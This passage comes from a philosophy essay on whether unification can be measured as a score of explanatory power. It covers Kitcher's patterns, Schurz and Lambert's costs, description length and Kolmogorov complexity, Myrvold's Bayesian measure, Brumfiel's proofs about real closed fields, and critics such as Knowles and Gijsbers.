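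Defenders of unification can also question the assumption that explanations must run forwards in every possible world. Perhaps people learned from experience that they do, and the lesson holds only because of facts such as the increase of entropy. If so, it is no objection that the score would give a different answer in a world where everything cast a shadow or where nothing ever mixed or decayed. We have few reliable intuitions about explanation in such worlds. The two directions also differ in practice in our own world. A passing star could disturb the solar system before the later time arrives, making the premises of the backward derivation false, whereas nothing can now change the forward derivation's premises about the past.

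If the direction of explanation is an empirical matter, we should expect a measure to reproduce it only when the corpus contains the facts it depends on. A list of planetary positions and Newton's laws would not be enough, so a tie for the planets would not show that the measure is faulty. The tower would still be a fair test for a corpus that describes the everyday world in detail.

### Adding causes by hand

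Schurz and Lambert address the problem more directly. In their theory, as Gijsbers describes it, the body of knowledge includes an explicit theory of what causes what. An argument from cause to effect gets a unification bonus, and an argument from effect to cause gets a penalty. Deriving the tower's height from its shadow therefore scores worse than deriving the shadow from the height. The same rule settles the cases of the planets and the ball.

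Schurz had a general reason for thinking that nothing less would work. Suppose a law states that A-events occur exactly when B-events do, and that A-events cause B-events. Anything else correlated with A is equally correlated with B, so explaining B by A and explaining A by B are equally unifying. Mulnix reports that Schurz did not regard this as damaging, because he thought that causal theories are themselves justified by their unifying power.

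The bonus means giving up Kitcher's aim of deriving causation from unification. If we tell a program that towers cause shadows and have it penalise arguments from effects, it will reject the shadow derivation, but that is no evidence that unification tracks explanation. The causal theory becomes one more input, and the score remains independent of individual taste as long as everyone uses the same theory. The bonus also doesn't help with the Rotary club derivation, which Gijsbers argues Schurz and Lambert have to accept too.

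One could also restrict the measure to laws and leave particular events to a causal theory. Salmon thought the two kinds of explanation were compatible. When an aeroplane speeds up for take-off, a helium balloon in the cabin moves forwards. A physicist can explain this by describing how air molecules push the balloon, or by citing Einstein's principle that acceleration has the same effects as gravity. Mulnix uses this example to defend Friedman, whose theory concerned only laws and so was never meant to cover the height of a particular tower. The restriction excludes the tower case, but Schurz's problem remains because it could also arise between two general laws that imply each other.

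Leaving causes out may also hinder research. *Explanation, Unification, and What Chemistry Gets from Causation*, a study of Kitcher's view applied to chemistry, considers what would happen if chemists gave up the concept of causation and relied on unifying patterns. At first sight they could still carry out their explanatory tasks, but they would have to count some patterns as explanatory that they now do not, and this might cut off some lines of inquiry. The same could happen to a machine rewarded for unification, since it would have no incentive to look for the mechanism behind a pattern that already scored well.

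### Asymmetry without causes

A theory of causes cannot break a tie in pure mathematics, because theorems do not cause one another. Kitcher argues that mathematicians still distinguish proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that merely establish it, and he counts unification's ability to account for this distinction in its favour. Baron and Norton similarly argue that a version of Kitcher's theory gives the right direction and standard of relevance for explanations in metaphysics.

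Kitcher's example from real analysis resembles the hexed salt. The theorem says that if a function has derivatives of every order and is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, it equals zero somewhere in between. One can argue for this from a picture. We can draw the graph without lifting the pencil, and it starts below the axis and ends above it, so it must cross the axis somewhere. In the nineteenth century, Bernard Bolzano objected that this argument convinces us of the theorem without giving the reason for it, because facts about curves are extraneous to a theorem about numbers and functions. He looked for a proof from the properties of the real numbers, and Karl Weierstrass later completed it.

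In modern terms, the proof uses the fact that the real numbers have no gaps, which means that every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Let c be the least upper bound of the points in the interval where the function is negative. If the function were negative at c, it would also be negative a little to the right, because a continuous function does not jump, and c would not be an upper bound. If it were positive at c, it would also be positive a little to the left, and there would be a smaller upper bound. So the function is zero at c.

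Because this proof uses only the continuity of the function, it also covers continuous functions so jagged that they have no slope at any point and nobody can draw their graphs. Kitcher holds that the proof is explanatory because it belongs to a pattern that yields more general results, while the argument from the picture applies only to the special case. He gave the same reason for preferring chemistry to hexing.

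His example from group theory resembles the tower. A group is a set with an operation, written here as multiplication. Under the usual axioms, the product of two members is always a member, (ab)c = a(bc), there is an identity element 1 with 1a = a1 = a, and every a has an inverse a⁻¹ with aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = 1. It follows that division is unique, because multiplying both sides of ax = b by a⁻¹ gives x = a⁻¹b as the only solution.

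For a finite set, the derivation also works in the opposite direction. Suppose we assume only the first two axioms and that division is unique wherever it is possible. Multiplying a by each member of the set then gives a different result each time. Since the set is finite, these results include every member, so some e satisfies ae = a and some x satisfies ax = e. One can show that e is the identity element, which makes x the inverse of a. The two sets of axioms therefore describe the same finite groups, yet mathematicians choose the first and sometimes call it more natural. Kitcher thinks that deriving inverses from unique division fails to explain them in the same way that deriving a tower's height from its shadow fails to explain the height.

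The score can distinguish the two derivations once we include infinite sets. The derivation of unique division from inverses works for every group, but the reverse derivation fails for some infinite sets, such as the positive whole numbers under addition. Subtraction, which plays the part of division here, is unique wherever it is possible, but there is no identity element because zero is not positive. Someone who started from unique division would need one pattern for finite groups and another for infinite ones.

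Infinite groups play the same role for the axioms as unlit objects did for the shadow pattern, and the result again depends on what the corpus contains. If the corpus covered only finite groups, both sets of axioms would yield the same theorems and the advantage would disappear. A program that scored a library of proofs could therefore rank the same pair of derivations differently depending on how much other mathematics the library contained.

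Kitcher also describes a case in which a wider theory explained several isolated results. By the end of the eighteenth century, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations of degree two, three and four, but had found them by separate tricks. For example, they solved cubic equations by using two substitutions that lead to an equation of degree six, which they could treat as a quadratic. Joseph-Louis Lagrange thought that these calculations did not show why such formulas exist, and he studied what happens to certain expressions when one permutes the solutions. Évariste Galois developed this into a general criterion for when an equation has a formula of this kind. Equations of the four lowest degrees then became special cases of one theory.

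But some pairs of theorems imply each other no matter how wide a range of number systems we consider. Bolzano's theorem for continuous functions, which says that a function that changes sign must be zero somewhere, follows from the fact that the real numbers have no gaps. Conversely, suppose that an ordered number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide has a gap, as the fractions do at √2. Let a function equal −1 below the gap and 1 above it. The function is continuous, since there is no number at the gap where it could jump, and it changes sign without ever being zero. The theorem is therefore true only in systems without gaps.

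One could thus build analysis on the absence of gaps and derive Bolzano's theorem, or assume the theorem and derive the absence of gaps. The two systems swap an assumption and a conclusion, much as forward and backward derivations swap the initial and final states, and the rest of analysis follows from either. Textbooks usually start from the absence of gaps, perhaps because most of the other theorems follow from it in fewer steps, but rule (C) does not compare the number of steps.

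## Counting costs and bits instead of patterns

Counting patterns or assumptions gives each one the same weight, whether it takes one line to state or a hundred pages. A cost can instead depend on length and complexity, and expressing a pattern's costs and benefits in the same unit lets us add them up. In 1994, Schurz and Lambert proposed assigning costs to the statements in a corpus. Other measures use the bit, a unit from information theory.

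### Paying for hypotheses

In *Unification and Explanation*, Schurz (2014) restates the theory. His version first splits the corpus into its smallest pieces, which he calls relevant elements. Roughly, each is a simple statement, the negation of one, or several of these joined by "or", with no superfluous part. The conjunction of Graham's law and the Boyle-Charles law splits into the two laws. So does the reworded version, "if Graham's law holds, then the Boyle-Charles law holds, and Graham's law holds", because logically equivalent statements always have the same elements. This removes the problem with Roche and Sober's repair, where rewording a conjunction changed the result.

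The next step sorts the elements into basic ones, which serve as premises, and assimilated ones, which we can infer from the basic ones by arguments we know. Each element has a weight, w, that reflects how complex it is to think about, and theories weigh more than reports of particular facts. The value of an element depends on its kind and its group:

| | Basic | Assimilated |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0 | +w |
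| Hypothesis | −w | 0 |

The higher the total, the more unified the corpus. Schurz and Lambert gave no numerical weights, but suppose a law weighs 10 and an observation 2. Adding the law lowers the total by 8 if it explains one observation (2 − 10 = −8) and raises it by 2 if it explains six (12 − 10 = +2).

Deriving a fact from itself adds no unification under these rules, because the fact stays among the basic elements. Longer circles don't help either, because if A follows from B and B from A, only one of them can be removed from the basis. Gijsbers describes this notion of unification as "coherence minus circularity".

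Explaining everything by God's wishes does even worse, because each fact needs its own hypothesis about what God wanted. Schurz holds that such a hypothesis weighs more than the fact it explains. If it weighs 3, explaining 100 facts changes the total by 200 − 300 − 10 = −110. He also notes that adding an absurd detail, such as "whatever God wants happens, provided he has white hair", makes the pattern more stringent. The detail would count in the pattern's favor under Kitcher's rules, but here it only lowers the total.

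The total score depends on which statements count as observations. In another of Schurz's examples, Peter's fall past a third-floor window is explained by his fall past the fifth-floor window a second earlier. The argument is valid and cites a cause, but Schurz finds it unsatisfying because the earlier fall needs explaining just as much. The score matches his judgment if the earlier fall is a hypothesis that subtracts at least as much as the explanation adds. But if a neighbour saw Peter pass the fifth floor, the earlier fall is an observation and subtracts nothing, so the same argument raises the total. A system rewarded for its total could therefore gain by labelling its guesses as observations.

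It is also unclear what counts as an observation in mathematics. If every theorem counts as a hypothesis, the theorems derived from the axioms add nothing to the total, which is just the cost of the axioms. Every library built on the same axioms then gets the same score, unless someone chooses certain theorems as the data.

### Description length

Description length supplies the numbers that Schurz and Lambert left unspecified. It is the number of bits needed to state a theory plus the number needed to state the facts using that theory. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes it as L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis and D is the data. The minimum description length principle, due to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes this sum.

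*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) uses a horse race to show how regularities save bits. Eight horses run many races, and we want to report the winners in 0s and 1s. Three bits per race are enough, since three binary digits have eight combinations. But suppose the favourite wins half the races, the next three horses win a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth, and the other four win one in 64 each. We can then give the favourite a one-bit codeword, the next three horses codewords of two, three and four bits, and the other four codewords of six bits each. The average falls to two bits per race. In general, the ideal codeword for an event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits.

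Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 throughout, so a very short program can print it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third is irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

To measure a pattern in bits, suppose a corpus lists 1,000 facts at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in all. Stating a pattern that the facts share takes 200 bits. Each fact then takes only 8 bits, enough to pick one of 256 ways of filling the pattern's blanks. The total is now 200 + 1,000 × 8 = 8,200 bits.

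This measures all three of Kitcher's factors in bits. Every pattern adds its own length to the total description, but each fact derived from this one saves 12 bits, so the pattern shortens the total from the seventeenth fact onwards. Greater stringency reduces the bits needed per fact. If the pattern allowed only 16 ways of filling the blanks, each fact would take 4 bits instead of 8, although the stricter instructions might take longer to state.

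In the earlier toy case, system A derives 10 facts from 2 patterns, and system B derives 12 from 3. If each derived fact saves 12 bits and the patterns are equally long, B's two extra facts save 24 bits, so B is better if a pattern takes fewer than 24 bits to state. If a pattern takes 200 bits, neither system is worth having, because A saves 120 bits but needs 400 to state its patterns, and B saves 144 but needs 600. The penalty for each pattern follows from its length, so nobody has to choose it.

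Self-derivation does not shorten the description here either. The filling instructions for "P, therefore P" must specify which sentences may replace P, and a list of 1,000 sentences at 20 bits each takes 20,000 bits, as many as the original corpus. The instructions could instead allow "any sentence that Mendel's pattern yields", but then the description has to include Mendel's pattern, and adding the self-derivation only makes it longer.

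Fusing two patterns is a harder case. Suppose 500 of the facts come from the chemists' pattern and 500 from Mendel's, and each pattern takes 200 bits to state. Each fact takes 8 bits, plus 1 bit to indicate which pattern it uses, so the total is 400 + 9,000 = 9,400 bits. Joining the patterns with "or" saves nothing, because the fused pattern still contains both texts and each fact still needs a bit to indicate which half applies. But if the language has a primitive term that means the whole disjunction and takes 10 bits, the total falls to 9,010 bits.

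That saving comes entirely from the change of language. A fair method of compression counts the decompression instructions as part of a text's compressed length, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out. If we also count the definition of the new term, the 400-bit saving disappears. But every description has to use some terms that it doesn't define, and someone has to choose which ones.

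### How much the language matters

One way to reduce this dependence is to use a general-purpose programming language, in which a program can define any other notation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints the text and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced the idea independently in the 1960s. They also proved the invariance theorem, which states that for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every text x,

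|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in another. If we have a short program for x in B, we can put a B-interpreter written in A in front of it to get a program for x in A. The new program is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x.

A community's choice of language matters less as a body of data grows, because the data's complexity usually grows too while the constant in the theorem stays fixed. However, a score always concerns a finite corpus. Suppose that the shortest statements of two rival systems take 8,200 and 8,700 bits in one language, and that the constant for a second language is 2,000 bits. The systems may then rank in the opposite order in the second language, because the theorem guarantees the ranking only if the gap is more than twice the constant.

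The constant can also be as large as we like. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to reverse the order of any two texts by designing a language that gives one long program a very short name. According to *LT^2C^2* (2013), for any sequence there is a machine on which its complexity is minimal. A larger corpus does not necessarily help, because two ways of organising the same library may differ by only a few definitions. So anyone who compares the compression of proof libraries such as Lean's Mathlib has to fix the language first, just as Kitcher had to fix the projectable predicates.

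Schurz's relevant elements also depend on the language. They stay the same under any rewording that keeps the same basic terms, but not when the basic terms change. For example, "the door is open" is a single element in a language whose basic terms are "the lamp is on" and "the door is open". If we replace the second term with "matched", meaning that both statements are true or both are false, that element becomes two: "the lamp is off or matched" and "the lamp is on or not matched".

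Another problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text. If one could, we could use it to write a second program that goes through all texts in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a text that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. Trying out every program shorter than the text does not work either, because some never stop and there is no general way to tell which.

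We can therefore find a short description but cannot, in general, prove that it is the shortest. A total of 8,200 bits is an upper limit that someone may later lower. Kitcher's rules had a similar limitation, since they could compare only the sets of patterns that people had thought of. Grünwald recommends restricted codes, such as one that describes data only by polynomials. A program can then compute the shortest description within the code, but it will miss any regularity that the code cannot express. He adds that once a hypothesis gives probabilities for the data, there is only one reasonable choice for L(D|H). But the length of the hypothesis, L(H), can be short in one code and very long in another, so this part of the total risks being arbitrary.

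### Making one fact informative about another

A probabilistic measure avoids having to price the hypothesis. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, measures how far a hypothesis makes separate phenomena informative about each other. Given background knowledge b, the information that one statement p gives about another, q, is

I(q, p | b) = log₂ [Pr(q | p & b) / Pr(q | b)].

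This is the number of bits by which learning p shortens the ideal codeword for q. The degree to which a hypothesis h unifies two pieces of evidence is the information they give about each other if h is true, minus the information they give without assuming h:

U(e₁, e₂; h | b) = I(e₁, e₂ | h & b) − I(e₁, e₂ | b).

Myrvold's main example compares Copernicus with Ptolemy. Mars goes round the sky in 1.88 years, and about every 2.14 years it appears to reverse direction for a while. In a basic earth-centred system, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre moves along a larger one, and we can adjust the two speeds separately, so we can't calculate the second figure from the first. If the planets orbit the sun, the reversal happens when the earth overtakes Mars, and the second figure follows from the first: 1.88/(1.88 − 1) is about 2.14. Counting circles would not distinguish the two systems,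 since each astronomer used over thirty, as Kuhn noted in a passage Myrvold quotes.

A mere conjunction earns no credit on this measure. If we assume that e₁ and e₂ are both true, each has a probability of 1, so learning one cannot change the probability of the other. The "blend" pattern, which scores poorly on Votsis's test, should earn no credit either. Myrvold also proves that unification counts as evidence. If we measure support in the same logarithmic way, the support that e₁ and e₂ together give to h is the sum of the support from each alone plus U.

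The probabilities in these formulas are degrees of justified belief. Myrvold does not assume there is one correct set, and he appeals to his readers' judgement about which are reasonable. The background b must leave out the evidence in question, so we have to consider what it would be reasonable to believe without that evidence.

These choices can change the score a good deal. Suppose each of the two figures for Mars has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that knowing one figure makes the other certain if the sun-centred hypothesis is true, and that the figures are independent if it is false. Someone who initially gives the hypothesis a probability of 1% gets a U of about 6.5 bits, while someone who gives it 50% gets about 1 bit, because the second person already expected the figures to be connected. The formula therefore lacks even the weakest grade of independence until people agree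 on the probabilities.

Deducing the observations from a theory also doesn't raise its score. Copernicus's system with every orbit and speed filled in entails both figures, so both have a probability of 1 and U cannot be positive. Myrvold gets a positive score only by leaving the numbers open, so that one observation determines another. The measure suits empirical theories with adjustable quantities, but it excludes the cases Friedman and Kitcher mainly had in mind and nearly all of mathematics.

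Myrvold (2016), in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, distinguishes this kind of unification from tracing what several phenomena have in common to a shared origin. He argues that only the first adds to the evidence for a hypothesis. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, reply that he defines evidence too narrowly and should include observations from outside the theory's intended domain. The dispute is about whether unified theories are more likely to be true, but a theory could be well supported without being easy to understand.

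### Who has to unpack it

The shortest description of a text looks random, because any regularity left in it could be used to shorten it further. In the reports of the horse races, for example, the ideal codewords make each new digit equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before, as in a series of coin tosses. Human readers depend on the repetition that compression removes. Reminders, examples and familiar turns of phrase let them guess what comes next and notice when they have misread something.

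Unpacking a short description can also take an enormous amount of work. A program could go through all possible texts in order of length and print the first one that is a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It would need little more than the statement of the hypothesis and the rules for checking a proof. The machine-found proof that Lean's community certified in November 2026 shows that a proof exists, so the program would eventually print one, but no computer could finish the search. The same method works for any theorem, so the first proof it finds has a Kolmogorov complexity hardly greater than that of the theorem itself, however long and difficult the proof is. One could add a penalty for each step of unpacking, but someone would have to decide how many steps equal one bit, which brings back the kind of trade-off that counting bits was meant to settle.

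Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, agrees that compression is central to understanding but requires that a person can use the compressed representation. On his account, one person understands something better than another in a given context if they can generate more of the relevant information from a shorter accurate representation. He describes a fellow student who memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and a few general methods, and can work out the rest.

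The system in that proof had only one connective, the Sheffer stroke, where p|q means "not both p and q". The stroke can replace all the usual connectives. "Not p" becomes p|p, and "p and q" becomes (p|q)|(p|q). The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected to unification theories on the grounds that such a system is more unified than ordinary logic but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most people could only memorise it, so for them it compresses nothing. Similarly, a computer can store a proof efficiently by recording recurring strings of symbols, but almost no one could reconstruct the proof that way.

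Having a tool does not remove this requirement. Wilkenfeld says that someone who knows only which button starts a program does not understand much of what the program predicts. The same would be true of someone who had the program that searches for a proof. *Compressing Graphs* develops his idea by treating the content of understanding as a compressible graph, which keeps the connections between ideas as well as the ideas.

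This makes the score depend on the reader again, since the same text may be a useful summary for a logician and meaningless to a beginner. We could still define the score for a standard reader, say a graduate student who knows a certain textbook and has an hour, so that everyone who applied the measure would get the same result. But somebody would have to find out what such readers can unpack in an hour, and we can't learn that from the text.

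### Direction and accidents

If we fix the language and measure in bits, pricing answers the objections about trade-offs and self-derivation. It does much less for explanations that run backwards. Suppose we record the heights of many towers and the lengths of their shadows. We can state each height and then whatever its shadow adds, or each shadow and then whatever the height adds. In an ideal code, the average number of bits is the same:

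H(height) + H(shadow | height) = H(shadow) + H(height | shadow).

Here, H is the average number of bits needed, and both sides equal the number needed for the pair. The equation, which Bédard calls the chain rule, holds for any two quantities, so we cannot tell from the bits alone which one explains the other. Myrvold's formula is also symmetric, because p always gives as much information about q as q does about p.

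A separate shadow pattern saves bits when records of the objects' origins are missing. For 1,000 buildings in an aerial photograph, a 200-bit pattern that saves 12 bits per building would shorten the description by 11,800 bits. Kitcher could still argue that the pattern is unnecessary if the origins of all the objects are on record.

Accidental generalisations also save bits. If one man in five in the destroyed town was bald, recording that a particular man was bald takes about 2.3 bits, and recording it separately for all 200 members of the Rotary club takes about 460. The sentence "All members of the Rotary were bald" might take 100. It shortens the list but does not explain why anyone was bald.

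Schurz and Lambert settle the direction of explanation by giving causal arguments a bonus that is separate from the costs. They justify the bonus by arguing that knowing a cause lets people control its effect, and they give partial credit to arguments that only predict. Schurz now accepts that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation. He compares explanation to the concept of a bird. Typical birds have wings and can fly, though some cannot fly, and typical explanations unify, cite causes and make their conclusions predictable, though some do only one of these.

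## Checking the score against mathematicians and ordinary readers

Schurz now holds that typical explanations unify but some do not. If he is right, a unification score will agree with people's understanding only part of the time. Finding out when requires comparing the score with experts' judgement and with experiments on readers. The best-known comparison with experts comes from real algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. A single mechanical procedure can prove a vast class of theorems there, so it should score very highly on a measure that counts patterns.

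### One procedure for a whole class of theorems

Many results of real algebraic geometry hold in number systems other than the real numbers. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) defines a real closed field as an ordered number system with the usual arithmetic in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The real numbers are one example. Another is the real algebraic numbers, which are the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. They include √2 but not π.

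Around 1930, Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides whether any elementary statement about such a system is true. Elementary statements may use addition, multiplication, "equals", "less than", logical words such as "and" and "not", and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". They may not refer to arbitrary sets or functions. The procedure removes the "for every number" and "there is a number" phrases one at a time. For instance, in an example like the one in *Can p-adic integrals be computed?*, it turns "there is a number x such that x² + bx + c = 0" into the equivalent condition b² − 4c ≥ 0, which doesn't mention x. If the statement has no other unknowns, the procedure ends with something like 0 < 1, which is easy to check.

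Every step of the procedure is valid in every real closed field, so an elementary statement that is true in one such field is true in all of them. Mathematicians call this the transfer principle. The procedure and the principle are usually named after Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg. *The Fundamental Theorem of Algebra made effective* (2008) points out that they also cover the core of classical geometry, once we describe points by coordinates.

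Gregory Brumfiel, who wrote a book on the subject in 1979, compared three ways to prove an elementary theorem for all real closed fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics* describes them:

- Run a decision procedure such as Tarski's.
- Prove the theorem for the real numbers with any available tools, then apply the transfer principle.
- Find a single argument that works in the same way in every real closed field.

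Brumfiel thought the first method might be tedious or even physically impossible to carry out. He refused to use the second because he thought such proofs "may logically prove a result but they do not explain it", except in the case of the real numbers. Every proof in his book uses the third method.

Bolzano's theorem for polynomials shows the difference. A polynomial that is negative at a and positive at b is zero somewhere in between. For the real numbers, this follows from the absence of gaps. The transfer principle then extends the theorem to the real algebraic numbers. But these do have gaps, so the proof gives a reason that does not apply to them.

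A uniform proof gives the same reason in every real closed field. It starts from the fact that every polynomial over such a field is a constant times factors of the form x − r and (x − u)² + v², where v is not zero. Factors of the second form are always positive, so if the polynomial changes sign between a and b, some factor x − r must change sign there, which means r lies between a and b.

### How Kitcher's count ranks the proofs

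In *Beyond Unification*, Hafner and Mancosu (2008) use Brumfiel's case to test Kitcher's theory. They observe that the elementary theory of real closed fields unifies many scattered theorems, but Brumfiel rejects it as a framework for proofs because such proofs generally don't explain. D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics* calls this an apparent counterexample in which the best systematisation yields proofs that mathematicians reject as unexplanatory.

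Suppose a textbook proves 500 elementary theorems using 25 patterns of uniform proof. Tarski's procedure proves the same 500 with one pattern, so it yields 500 conclusions per pattern instead of the textbook's 20. With a penalty of λ per pattern, the procedure scores 500 − λ and the textbook scores 500 − 25λ. The procedure can also prove any other true elementary statement. Transfer is almost as economical, since it adds one pattern to ordinary analysis and extends every elementary theorem about the real numbers to all the other fields.

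Kitcher could reply that the procedure's pattern is not stringent. Once we choose a theorem, the procedure dictates every step, but it accepts any elementary statement as the theorem. Rule (C) may therefore leave the two systems unranked. To rank the textbook higher, we would have to subtract an extra penalty of more than 24λ for the procedure's looseness. If the textbook needed 100 patterns, the penalty would have to exceed 99λ. The right penalty therefore depends on the rival system, so we cannot find it by examining the procedure. A very large penalty for looseness would also count against broad patterns that people find explanatory, such as Newton's.

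Kitcher's 1981 test for spurious unification rejects the procedure, as desired, because the last line of the procedure's pattern is a bare letter that stands for the theorem. But Gijsbers found this test both too strong and too weak. Transfer proofs also pass it, because their last line has the form "S is true in the field F", which contains fixed words.

Penalizing derivations for their length has a similar limitation. Tarski's original procedure is very slow, so its derivations would be heavily penalized, but a transfer proof adds only a line or two to a proof for the real numbers. The penalty would also change whenever someone improved the procedure, as George Collins did in 1975.

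A better reply is to score a larger part of mathematics. Algebraists also factor polynomials in number systems that are not real closed, where Tarski's procedure does not apply. They need some of the uniform patterns for that work anyway, so the procedure is partly redundant. But it still yields elementary theorems that nobody has proved uniformly. Adding it to the larger system therefore gives more patterns and more conclusions, and rule (C) does not rank the system with the procedure against the one without it. Hafner and Mancosu conclude only that Kitcher's model is incomplete as it stands.

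In *Proof Style and Understanding in Mathematics I*, Jamie Tappenden explores Kitcher's approach sympathetically and argues that what matters is the quality of the patterns, such as their depth or fruitfulness, not their number. This fits Brumfiel's preference. But a program could use the idea only if someone defined depth or fruitfulness without relying on a mathematician's opinion.

### Whether mathematicians agree with each other

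One mathematician's refusal to use a method might be a matter of taste. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to judge the explanatory value of several proofs of the same proposition. They used comparative judgement, in which people repeatedly choose the better of two items and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. The proofs included a one-line proof, a visual proof, a proof by contradiction and a proof using a Taylor series. The mathematicians agreed extremely closely, though their assessments conflicted with some claims in the philosophical literature.

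The high agreement suggests that experts' preferences among proofs are stable enough to compare a score with. But it is not evidence that the experts learned more from the proofs they preferred, and one proposition is a small sample. The study also compared individual proofs, while Kitcher's theory scores whole systems.

Philosophers have also proposed cases where an explanation does not improve the system. D'Alessandro cites Christopher Pincock for a case where mathematicians found an explanatory proof but not a better systematisation. *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice* (2025), a survey of how 5,000 papers talk about explanation, lists more. In one, a paper explains why a certain number in an algorithm leaves the remainder 1 on division by a power of a prime. The explanation refers to earlier steps of the same algorithm, and it is unclear how this would help to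 unify mathematics. A language model appears to have written the list, so it is better treated as a source of possible cases than as expert testimony.

Some explanations in mathematics are not proofs, as Hafner and Mancosu had pointed out in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*. D'Alessandro describes an example from Marc Lange. The derivative of a finite sum of functions is the sum of their derivatives, but this can fail for an infinite sum. To explain why, mathematicians show where the usual proof fails. One step requires taking the smallest of several positive numbers, and an infinite set of positive numbers may have no smallest member. This argument shows only that one proof of the rule doesn't work for infinite sums, not that the rule itself fails for them. Kitcher's procedure counts only derivations of accepted statements, so it would not count the argument as an explanation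 of the failure.

### Understanding one thing and understanding everything

Knowles (2021), in *Unification and mathematical explanation*, argues that when people judge explanations, they are concerned with understanding the particular thing being explained. Much of his evidence comes from everyday uses of mathematics. A parent cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. A train that leaves at two o'clock and travels 10 kilometres at 10 kilometres per hour arrives at three because 10 divided by 10 is 1. The arithmetic seems to explain the first fact but only helps us calculate the second. People can see this difference without considering which derivation belongs to a simpler theory of the world.

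Defenders of unification can reply that explaining a particular thing always contributes to unification. Knowles considers two versions of this reply. In one, Schurz and Lambert hold that we understand a fact locally when we derive it from facts that fit better into what we already believe. But arithmetic always fits better than a fact about a train, so by this standard the train calculation would count as an explanation too.

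Sorin Bangu proposed a different connection in 2017. On his view, as Knowles reports it, an explanatory unification shows that apparently different phenomena are at bottom the same kind of thing, as Newton did for motion in the heavens and on earth. We then understand each phenomenon better because we have a better conception of what it is. Bangu calls this an "epochal intellectual achievement". Knowles objects that if understanding requires such an achievement, hardly any application of mathematics provides understanding, and the strawberry explanation would not count. The objection applies to using Bangu's theory for mathematical explanations, but Bangu was mainly concerned with how science explains regularities.

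Another of Knowles's examples shows how wide application can be mistaken for explanatory power. A rectangular mattress has four positions on its bed, and it sags unevenly if it is always turned the same way. Doing the same turn twice returns it to where it started, so it reaches at most two of the four positions. The same fact explains why a rectangular rug fades unevenly in the sun. The explanation of the mattress is complete without the rug, though it is striking that one piece of mathematics covers both. Knowles allows that looking for unification can help people find better explanations, but he doubts that unification is what makes them better.

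A score for a whole library could therefore be accurate and still poorly predict whether a reader will follow a particular proof in it. It would have to predict something else, such as how well readers can apply what they learned in one part of the library to another.

### Explanations that disunify

Gijsbers goes further and argues that an explanation can make a body of knowledge less unified. He starts from Schurz's example of Peter falling past an office window. Schurz denied that Peter's fall past a higher floor explains this, but he accepted the explanation that the fire brigade was testing a jumping sheet. He argued that the premises of an explanation must need less explanation than its conclusion.

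Gijsbers replies that the fire brigade's test is at least as surprising as the fall. Suppose the chance of a test with Peter as the jumper is 1 in 10,000 on any given day, and that such a test would certainly make him fall past the window. The chance of the fall is then at least 1 in 10,000, and higher if he might also fall for other reasons. Schurz had said that whether an event needs explanation depends on whether we can see how it could have happened, not on how probable it is. But anyone who can see how the test could have happened can also see how the fall could have. On Gijsbers's account, people stop asking questions after hearing about the fire brigade because they have lost interest, not because their beliefs have become more unified.

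Gijsbers's example from science is Max Planck's work on the radiation of hot bodies. The hypothesis that light comes in separate packets of energy explained how the strength of the radiation varies with wavelength, but it conflicted with the wave theory of light, which connected many other facts. At the time, almost nobody believed the packets were real, and neither did Planck. Gijsbers argues that if Planck had believed in them, he would rightly have regarded his theory as a good explanation, even though it made physics less unified.

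Kitcher could answer that physicists came to understand the packets when the packets became part of a highly unified quantum theory. This is plausible, but a score applied in 1900 would still have penalized Planck's hypothesis. Gijsbers concludes that unification measures how believable an explanation's premises are. If he is right, a low score may be a reason to check whether a result is true, but not a reason to think it explains nothing. If a computer has already checked the proof, we don't need the score to decide whether to believe the result.

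### Intelligible to whom

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks make understanding depend on the skills of particular scientists as well as on the theory. They call a theory intelligible to a group of scientists if those scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

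Standards of intelligibility have also changed. Many of Newton's contemporaries found it unintelligible that the sun could attract the earth across empty space. Later physicists became used to the idea and explained other forces in the same way. De Regt and Dieks treat unification as one of several tools for achieving understanding, along with causal stories and visual models, and scientists in different periods have preferred different tools.

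On this view, Tarski's procedure is a weak explanation because one usually has to run it to learn what it implies, so hardly anyone can anticipate the result. The uniform proof about polynomials is a better explanation because someone who knows how polynomials factor can anticipate its conclusion.

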